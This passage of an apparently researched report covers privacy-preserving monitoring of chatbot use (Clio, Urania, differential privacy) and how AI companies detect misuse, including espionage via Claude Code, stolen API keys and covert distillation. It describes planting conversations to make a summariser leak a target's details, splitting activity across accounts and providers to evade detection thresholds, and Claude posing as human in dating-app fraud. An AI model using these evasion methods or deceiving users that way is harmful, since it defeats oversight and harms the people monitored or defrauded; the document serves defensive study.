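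A rough calculation supports Anthropic where the target is one person with one conversation. If a study samples one conversation in 40, the attacker cannot control how many planted conversations enter the sample, so stopping one short of the minimum does not work. The attacker could instead plant far more. With 1,000 planted conversations in a dataset of 100,000, 9% of targets still landed in the planted cluster in the Claude version. But Clio describes a cluster from about 50 randomly chosen summaries, so the target's would be among them only 5% of the time. The target's conversation also has only a one in 40 chance of being sampled. The overall chance that Clio uses the target's summary to describe the planted cluster is therefore about one in 9,000, and the attacker would have to plant 40,000 conversations to get that chance.

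The attacker's odds are much better against a target with many conversations. If a company's staff send thousands of requests about the same unannounced product, some will almost certainly enter the sample. This risk would arise only if Anthropic opened its research programme to business customers' data.

Annamalai and colleagues also tested a disguised attack, in which the published description looked like an ordinary request with the disease hidden inside it. Against the Claude version, the attacker named a disease for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without the disguise. They did not test the effect on misuse detection, but if planted text can change how Clio describes a cluster, a spammer might use it to give a spam campaign an innocent label.

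### Leaks through quotation

Descriptions can also leak private details without an attack if the software that writes them quotes users. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by planting canaries, which are unique made-up strings such as email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Mehta grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and had software describe each cluster by quoting examples. The descriptions leaked at least one canary for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

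Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching to remove email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings from the rest. No canaries leaked, but published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The filter included patterns written to match the canaries, which makes the result less reassuring. The benchmark also counts only exact copies, although Clio paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them. It would not count a description of a 47-year-old man with lung disease as a leak.

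### Differential privacy

Filters stop only the leaks that their designers anticipated. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a published result, whatever else they know and however many conversations they plant. It does this by adding random noise. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

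Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The second number, δ, is a very small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails, and the calculations below set it to zero. If ε is 1, including a record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Marta, the baker in the earlier example, has a conversation in the dataset. After seeing a result published at ε = 1, they could justifiably raise that estimate to 23% at most. At ε = 5, the multiplier is 148 and the estimate could rise to 94%.

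For a simple count, a common method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. If one record can change the count by at most k, the noise needs a standard deviation of

√2 · k / ε

Analysts can process the noisy result in any way without weakening the guarantee. However, each new release from the same records does weaken it, because the values of ε add up. A provider that published a weekly report on the same clients at ε = 1 could reach a total of 52 by the end of the year.

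### Usage summaries with a formal guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply such a guarantee to written summaries by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the final descriptions. Their system, developed at Google, works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and software embeds the summary, as in Clio.
2. A clustering algorithm with added noise chooses the cluster centres, and the software assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small.
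3. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts them, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
4. A model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

A planted instruction might corrupt the keywords for its own conversation, but it cannot make the last model repeat someone else's words. This protection comes with a loss of detail. In one test, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system that Liu and colleagues built for comparison, a simplified Clio, filed the conversation under Russian language support. Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to keyword lists that may lack words such as "Russian".

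The Urania paper measured the wider loss on a public set of chatbot conversations by checking how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The totals below include the privacy budget used by every step.

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with the weakest protection tested to 300 with the strongest. The strongest setting, ε = 5, is still weak compared with the example above. AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judges scored them separately.

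Liu and colleagues also ran a simple attack to detect whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents this as evidence that Urania gives significantly stronger protection. But chance could easily produce a gap of that size in only 200 runs, and the mathematical proof is much better evidence than this test.

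Annamalai and colleagues tried their own attack on Urania at the very weak settings of ε = 25 and ε = 50. With Claude models, the attacker answered correctly 100% of the time against Clio, but 48% of the time against Urania at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50. With Qwen, the figure was still 100% at ε = 50, so a system can satisfy the formal definition and still give little protection if ε is large enough.

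By 2026, Google was using Urania on real traffic with a far smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. With that ε, one conversation can make any result only about 4% more likely. Google drew the conversations at random, which strengthens the guarantee because a conversation outside the sample cannot affect the result.

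The study still produced about 800 clusters, some quite specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". An odd request can appear in the results if enough people make it. But the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and noise prevented them from precisely comparing the language people used in different categories. They were also studying popular uses, so the clusters don't show whether Urania could detect a small group of attackers.

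### Keeping the provider out as well

Urania protects people from readers of the published summaries, but the company that runs it still holds the conversations. Google's system for provably private insights also restricts what the company can see. It uses trusted execution environments, sections of a computer chip that keep data encrypted in memory and let outsiders verify which program is running. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, and *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google applies it to Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones.

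If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts a transcript and uploads it with a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service inside the secure hardware gives the decryption key only to those programs. A small Gemma model, also running in that hardware, sorts the transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The software counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to the counts and releases only these totals. Google publishes the code so that outsiders can check what the hardware runs.

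The protection depends on the chips, which have known weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet stop leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes or how it uses memory. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* presents a design that adds cryptography to reduce the dependence on the chips. The secure hardware also limits the analysis. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's production system ran a model with only 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors and handled up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Urania-style clustering was still future work.

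Capping contributions also reduces accuracy. The software must limit how much each contributor can add to the totals, because otherwise no finite amount of noise could hide the largest contributions. When an analyst does not know where to set the cap, the system sets it near the 83rd percentile and trims any contribution above it. This does little harm to a study of popular features, but a spammer may well be one of the heaviest contributors, and trimming would then remove some of the evidence that a safety team needs.

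### Protecting a user or protecting a client

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Urania protects a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user with many conversations as an open problem. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder results as protecting each user at ε = 1, while Cheu and colleagues specify that the system protects one upload from one device. The two descriptions agree only if each person contributes one upload to the analysis.

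A client organisation needs a guarantee that covers all its users together. Suppose 100 employees of a bank each ask a model about the same planned merger. A guarantee for each employee hides whether a particular employee asked, but the bank wants to hide that anyone did. Protecting the bank requires enough noise to conceal all its conversations together.

The accuracy lost to differential privacy is easy to calculate. Suppose a provider publishes the monthly number of flagged conversations at ε = 1, and a campaign adds 300 to the total.

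| What the noise protects | Most it can contribute | Standard deviation of the noise | Size of the campaign in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1.4 | 212 |
| One user | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| One client | 1,000 | 1,414 | 0.21 |

The campaign is obvious when the privacy guarantee protects each user, but when it protects each client, the noise alone would add 300 or more to the total in 37% of months. If the provider then accepted a false alarm in 1% of months, a campaign would need about 3,900 flagged conversations for a 50% chance of detection. The provider may have no option between these two, because it cannot cap each customer's contribution when an API client sends all its customers' requests through one account.

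A lower cap helps when a campaign is spread thinly across clients. The earlier campaign added one event at each of 100 clients. If the provider counts at most ten events per client, the noise has a standard deviation of 14, about the same as the ordinary variation in the total. The combined standard deviation is 20, so the campaign raises the total by five standard deviations. But if the 300 flagged conversations all come from three clients, the provider counts at most 30 of them, and the campaign is hard to distinguish from noise.

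### The limit on detecting rare threats

No better algorithm can avoid this problem when an attack affects only one client. Differential privacy requires the published result to look nearly the same with or without that client's data, so an alarm based on the result must behave nearly the same too. If each client has protection at ε = 1 and the alarm goes off falsely in 1% of months, it can detect an attack on one client at most 2.7% of the time. The maximum is 7.4% for an attack on two clients and 20% for three.

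At five clients, the formula no longer rules out reliable detection, but the noise still makes it difficult. In the earlier example, linking the original records by a thousand rare traits gave a false match only about once in 37 years. Suppose the provider instead publishes, at ε = 1, a noisy monthly count of the clients affected by each trait. Noise alone would raise about three of the thousand counts to five or more every month. This assumes each client can affect only one count. If a client could affect several, the noise would have to be larger.

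A provider could therefore use client-level differential privacy to tell its customers that an attack is widespread, but not to find an attack aimed at only a few of them. Its investigators would need the original records and a way to link them to accounts to find such an attack, and they would have neither if the provider could see its traffic only through a system like the one in Recorder.

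## Tracing misuse across accounts: what AI companies' threat reports show

Anthropic and OpenAI have teams that trace misuse to individual accounts, and both companies publish reports on some of their findings. The reports cover attacks on computer systems, fraud, and influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Security professionals call such material threat intelligence, meaning findings about attackers and their methods, gathered to help defenders recognise them. These reports are the best public evidence of what record linkage achieves at an AI company, although the companies choose which cases to publish.

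### How an investigation runs

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work of countering misuse into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first lead can come from the company's detection tools, staff who enforce its rules, outside partners or public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, identifies the first lead in many of its cases.

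| First lead | What Anthropic went on to find |
|---|---|
| A safety classifier blocked a grant application for research on altering a virus | A platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve |
| A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group | An account producing daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic |
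| A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its own platform | An account writing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50 |
| Anthropic's internal detections | An election-manipulation service in Malaysia with about 1,000 fake accounts on X |

When a lead points to a single account, investigators look for others that share something with it. Anthropic traced 29 accounts to one producer of fake news in Bangladesh and 16 to two linked Iranian surveillance units. Investigators of a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents found a second group of accounts through infrastructure it shared with the first.

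AI companies can also trace misuse by matching accounts against outside data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that wrote phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets. The accounts' activity overlapped with that of groups security firms were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

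Linking accounts can identify misuse even when an account's content gives no cause for alarm. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of freelancers in Russia who were developing software for a military drone swarm. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so a classifier scoring them would have had nothing to flag. Linkage could also wrongly implicate an innocent account.

A company can be sure that an account broke its rules, and can close the account, without knowing who was behind it. Anthropic linked an operation to recruit informants in Syria to the Chinese government's interests, but had only low confidence that a contractor ran it rather than a state agency. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled North Korean operations, but said it could not independently attribute the accounts.

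A ban may not keep people out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life scientists' platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. A ban ended the consultant's work with Claude but did not stop the system, which runs on local machines with a local model.

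Anthropic also uses what it learns about a group's habits to build new detectors, in case the group returns. If an attack has affected other organisations, Anthropic may notify them and the authorities. It also gives other companies indicators, which are traces of an attacker that they can search for, such as an internet address, a domain or a prompt pattern.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

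In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

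Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave sworn testimony about the case that December. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. An automated system raised an alarm, and people began investigating immediately. Anthropic's automated systems include classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which search data for patterns that analysts specify. Graham's prepared statement does not identify which system raised the alarm, but according to Anthropic's report, the attack triggered detection because it was sustained.

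Over the next ten days, staff banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Staff also used Claude extensively to analyse the data. The evidence of who was responsible included technical traces, the choice of targets and the operators' working hours. The operators worked during Chinese business hours, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off.

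The attackers had divided the work among many accounts. Graham testified that the separate parts of such an attack often seem benign, but form a malicious pattern when put together. Linking the accounts helped Anthropic map the campaign and identify organisations to warn. A target could have discovered the intrusion into its own network, but would not have seen the attacks on the other 29 targets.

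It is less clear whether pooling produced the first alarm, because sustained activity in one account might have been enough to trigger it. Neither the report nor Graham's statement gives the number of accounts or how many had already set off alarms separately. The pooling joined the attackers' own accounts, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that Anthropic also combined records from the organisations under attack, which may not have been its clients.

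Detection came after the harm for the organisations that the attackers had already entered. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, judged two weeks to be fast for such a complex case, but noted that the attackers could keep working on 30 targets in the meantime. SANS also wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, repeating an error that Anthropic corrected the day after publishing its blog post of the same title (2025). At its peak, the attack involved thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still fast enough for an automated attacker to do a great deal in two weeks.

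### Three weeks on a client's stolen key

The September 2026 report describes a case that concerns client organisations more directly. Anthropic investigated several criminals it suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The criminals stole API keys belonging to Anthropic's clients during their break-ins. Anyone with such a key can send requests that the provider attributes and bills to the client.

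The attackers used one key for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe a digital-identity platform and continue an attack on a non-profit they had already breached. Anthropic describes no other targets for that key and doesn't give a total number of targets. The suspected affiliates reached many more organisations by other means. One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company.

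Anthropic also does not say what first revealed the stolen key. The client might easily have missed the theft. Suppose its software normally sends 50,000 requests a day, give or take 5,000, and the thief adds 2,000. The total would still look normal. If the client kept good records, it could detect the theft without pooled monitoring by comparing its bill with its own log of the requests its software sent.

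A provider can also recognise the thief's behaviour. Anthropic found that when these criminals obtained a victim's key, they moved their own attack work onto it. A provider that had learned their habits from accounts it had already banned could look for the same habits under its clients' keys. Anthropic compared the affiliates' methods to try to establish that separate clusters of activity belonged to one operation. However, it does not say that this comparison led it to the key, so the case only illustrates how pooling could help.

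Searching this way also means examining an account full of legitimate business traffic. Under zero data retention, the provider would have little of that traffic to search.

Another attacker in the same report, a French-speaking activist, used stolen keys for a month in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and at least 14 break-ins. Both attackers did serious damage before losing access.

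### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether misuse is becoming more dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, tried to measure this by comparing 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected the 832 from a larger group of such accounts, choosing those with enough detail to classify.

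The team summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 broader tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. The team recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Most accounts used Claude for preparation. For example, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network.

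Guru and colleagues then gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for one makes the whole score zero. Someone who wrote working malware but had no known victim might appear harmless. Adding the factors avoids this problem, but the result measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

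The share of actors with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because if each half contained about 416 accounts, chance would typically produce a difference of only about three percentage points.

Changes in detection are harder to rule out, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may have contributed to the rise. Even with no change in the real mix of attackers during the year, the same rise would appear if higher-risk accounts became about 2.5 times as likely, relative to lower-risk ones, to end up in the study. The study included only accounts that had been caught, banned and documented in detail, and improvements at any of those stages could have changed the mix. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which the company improved during the year.

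Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, includes evidence that does not depend on the score. From the first half to the second, the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised system rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. This fits the claim that attackers were using AI at later, more damaging stages. But the figures come from the same selected accounts, so the same doubt applies.

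Guru and colleagues also don't make clear how they counted groups with several accounts. They refer to 832 accounts and 832 actors interchangeably, although the espionage group alone used many accounts. If they counted each of a group's accounts separately, a few large groups could have shifted the percentages.

The study is more convincing on the limits of judging attackers by the number of techniques they use. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors did. Guru and colleagues argue that the danger came from how the group had Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human involvement, which ATT&CK has no entry for. A monitor that ranked attackers by technique count would have placed the group among dozens of medium-risk actors.

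### Operations that use several companies' models

OpenAI publishes case studies rather than a comparable study of risk scores. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Many of the requests in those cases, such as translating a text or modifying code, could be innocent or harmful depending on the context, so OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

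OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. A worried customer may paste in the same message that a scammer asked ChatGPT to write. If a classifier flagged both uses at the same rate, up to three-quarters of its flags would fall on people trying to protect themselves. An account's wider history could help distinguish scammers from their potential victims.

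The October report says that actors increasingly appeared to use several models. For instance, one Russian operation had ChatGPT write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' systems. By February 2026, OpenAI had evidence that an operation had gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that colleagues had launched the campaign without its help. The reports described a wider programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned of the programme from one indiscreet user, and pooling its own records would have revealed little about work done on other models.

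A fraud case in Anthropic's 2026 report shows that a provider may see only part of an operation even when its own model handles most of it. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 real people talked with more than 4,700 invented personas. The studio also used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to produce profile pictures.

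Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the scheme to make money by deceiving people. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app. Investigators had to look more broadly at the accounts to recognise the fraud, and Anthropic then passed details to the other AI companies involved. Because the client was committing the fraud, no client could have detected it from its own records.

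Published reports can also help one company connect its cases to another's. In 2025, OpenAI read about an influence operation that Anthropic had disrupted and linked it to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. In the Kenyan case, a private tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation on Claude.

The two companies' findings about how much AI helps attackers are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers novel capabilities. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign. Graham testified that this campaign also relied on known methods. Its advantage was speed and scale, which a search for new techniques would not detect.

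### What the reports do not count

Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified, and says they are not typical. The reports therefore cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. They also give no miss rate, no false-positive rate and no comparison with monitoring each account separately.

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the report, those in Kenya and the Central African Republic, through tips from outsiders. Its own systems had apparently missed them. The nine cases can't be used to estimate a miss rate, because they were not a random sample and other operations may have gone entirely undetected.

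Better records of outside tips would allow a rough estimate of how many operations go undetected. Suppose a provider's detectors find 60 operations in a year, and outside groups independently find 20, including 12 that the provider also found. The detectors caught 12 of those 20, or 60%, which suggests a total of about 100 operations. Together, the two sources found 68, so about 32 escaped both. The real number would probably be higher, because an operation conspicuous enough for one source to find is often easier for the other to find too.

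False positives are just as hard to assess. Anthropic does not report how many accounts its investigators examined and cleared, or how many bans they reversed. In one search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and identified roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Such a search may still be worthwhile, but it exposes a lot of legitimate work to scrutiny.

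A provider could measure what pooling adds by scoring old records twice, first with each account alone and then with accounts linked. It could compare when each method detected misuse and how many innocent accounts each flagged. Anthropic and OpenAI have the records to do this, at least for clients whose data they keep, but their threat reports do not include such a test.

The size of the harm can also be uncertain. OpenAI banned a romance-scam network in Cambodia that it thought was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It based this estimate mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and could not verify their claims. Criminals may exaggerate their success to their bosses, or not mention their largest thefts to ChatGPT.

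### Detection before or after harm

AI companies have the best chance of acting early when someone uses AI to prepare an operation. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operators had used its later stages against real targets.

AI providers can also see influence operations before they reach social media. Anthropic rates how far these operations spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Of the eight operations it rated in 2026, one was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

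These modest ratings do not prove that Anthropic stopped the operations in time. One network of about 70 fake news sites had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little attention. Anthropic calls this an early disruption, but the articles were already public, and readers might have kept ignoring the sites even without a ban. The radio propaganda in the Central African Republic was already airing daily.

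Live attacks on computer systems leave much less time to respond. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. An investigation that starts days later cannot prevent that theft, but the AI provider can still warn the victim and may be able to protect the next target. Pooling helps protect later targets because the provider can search other accounts for the methods it has just uncovered.

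### Why the companies publish

Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar activity and give governments and civil society a clearer picture of new threats. OpenAI says it publishes so that the industry and wider society can identify and avoid such threats. The link OpenAI made after reading Anthropic's report shows that publication can produce useful leads.

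Providers also see evidence of misuse that others cannot. An AI provider may see someone planning an influence operation, while a social media company usually encounters it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic makes a similar argument about biological research, saying that no private company had previously published evidence of potential weapons-related misuse on its own platform. Waiting for reliable detection rates would delay warnings that other defenders could use immediately.

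The companies also have policy aims. Anthropic cites its biological cases to support retaining data, and Graham used the espionage campaign to argue for restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Outside confirmation is therefore useful, and it exists for parts of some cases. Microsoft separately described how a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report stole data through hotel Wi-Fi. The FBI publicly warned about a scam in OpenAI's February report, in which criminals posed as lawyers to defraud people who had already lost money to other scams.

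## Distillation campaigns and data sharing between rival AI companies

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic does not allow rivals to distil Claude. In 2026, it accused seven Chinese AI companies of doing this covertly, mostly through thousands of fake accounts. These campaigns provide a strong argument for comparing records across accounts, and they gave competing American companies a reason to share what they knew.

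### Why one account can look harmless

A distiller needs many good answers to use as training examples, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Most requests for such answers could come from an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and offer insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A market research firm might send the same prompt. The pattern becomes clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all seeking the same narrow skill.

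Spreading requests across many accounts keeps each account's traffic low. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, sent Claude almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is light use even for one person. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which few people could type but a company's software could easily send.

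Repeated prompts alone are weak evidence of distillation. An insurer that uses Claude to sort claims may send the same instructions 50,000 times a week, and firms that share software may send identical prompts. To distinguish these clients from a distiller, a provider needs other evidence that the accounts are linked, such as shared payment cards or traffic that rises and falls at the same times.

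### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic disclosed distillation campaigns by three companies in February 2026 and by seven in September, including the original three. It reported the number of exchanges in eight campaigns.

| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
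| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
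| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times February's total, but four-fifths of them came from Alibaba. Anthropic had also improved its detectors since February, so the increase is a poor measure of how fast distillation grew.

Anthropic identified each company from different evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical details attached to each request. Metadata in Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was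 training, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

Attribution is harder when several companies use the same middlemen. Commercial proxy services resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One managed more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second, and some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account linked to a proxy network therefore probably broke Anthropic's access rules, but its user may not have been distilling anything. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious traffic instead of banning accounts one at a time.

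Some copying leaves no suspicious account. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from proxy services that people used to access Claude. These services also send traffic through cloud platforms, where Anthropic may see less than on its own service.

By tracing the campaigns in its September investigation, Anthropic also saw confidential records from other companies' customers, who had never knowingly used Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. The forwarded material included working login details for a Russian government database and the internal plans of a Chinese technology company.

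### The accusations and the replies

The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo from the White House science office that blamed mostly China-based actors. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). The first five are also on Anthropic's list. This overlap makes the accusations somewhat more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own data.

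The advisory also mistakenly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

Anthropic's disclosures include no replies from the companies it accuses. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself but objects to the fake accounts, stolen credentials and lack of permission, which the officials' defence does not address.

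Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors in the developers' progress. Counts of exchanges cannot settle this, because they do not measure how much a model improved after training on those exchanges.

### Why one provider's records may not be enough

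Distillers can spread their work across providers as well as accounts. Suppose each of three providers investigates any group of 500 or more accounts that send the same unusual prompt. A distiller could open 400 accounts with each provider, 1,200 in total, and stay below all three thresholds. If one provider discovered the prompt by other means and shared it, the others could search for it immediately.

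Anthropic's account of Zhipu's campaign shows why a provider might want such a warning, since better defences at one company pushed part of the attack onto a competitor. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker than Fable's. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

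The security agencies recommend comparing activity across AI providers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between models. Anthropic was already doing some of this by February 2026. It gave technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and industry partners who had seen the same actors sometimes helped confirm who was responsible.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

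The main channel for sharing between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. The members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about:

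- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and ways of corrupting training data;
- threats, including possible attackers, their methods and the indicators they leave behind;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Under the agreement, a company can use another member's warning to improve its detectors, test its models or prepare for incidents, but only for safety and security. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its announcements do not explain how those systems work or how it would discover that a member had used a warning for commercial advantage.

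In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling questions about biology and cybersecurity that could serve good or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI developers. It gave no figures for how often members had exchanged information or what the exchanges had prevented.

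Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. Distillation through fake accounts could fit the agreement's definition of a threat, which covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. The Forum's policy brief, published five weeks after the Bloomberg story, does not mention distillation.

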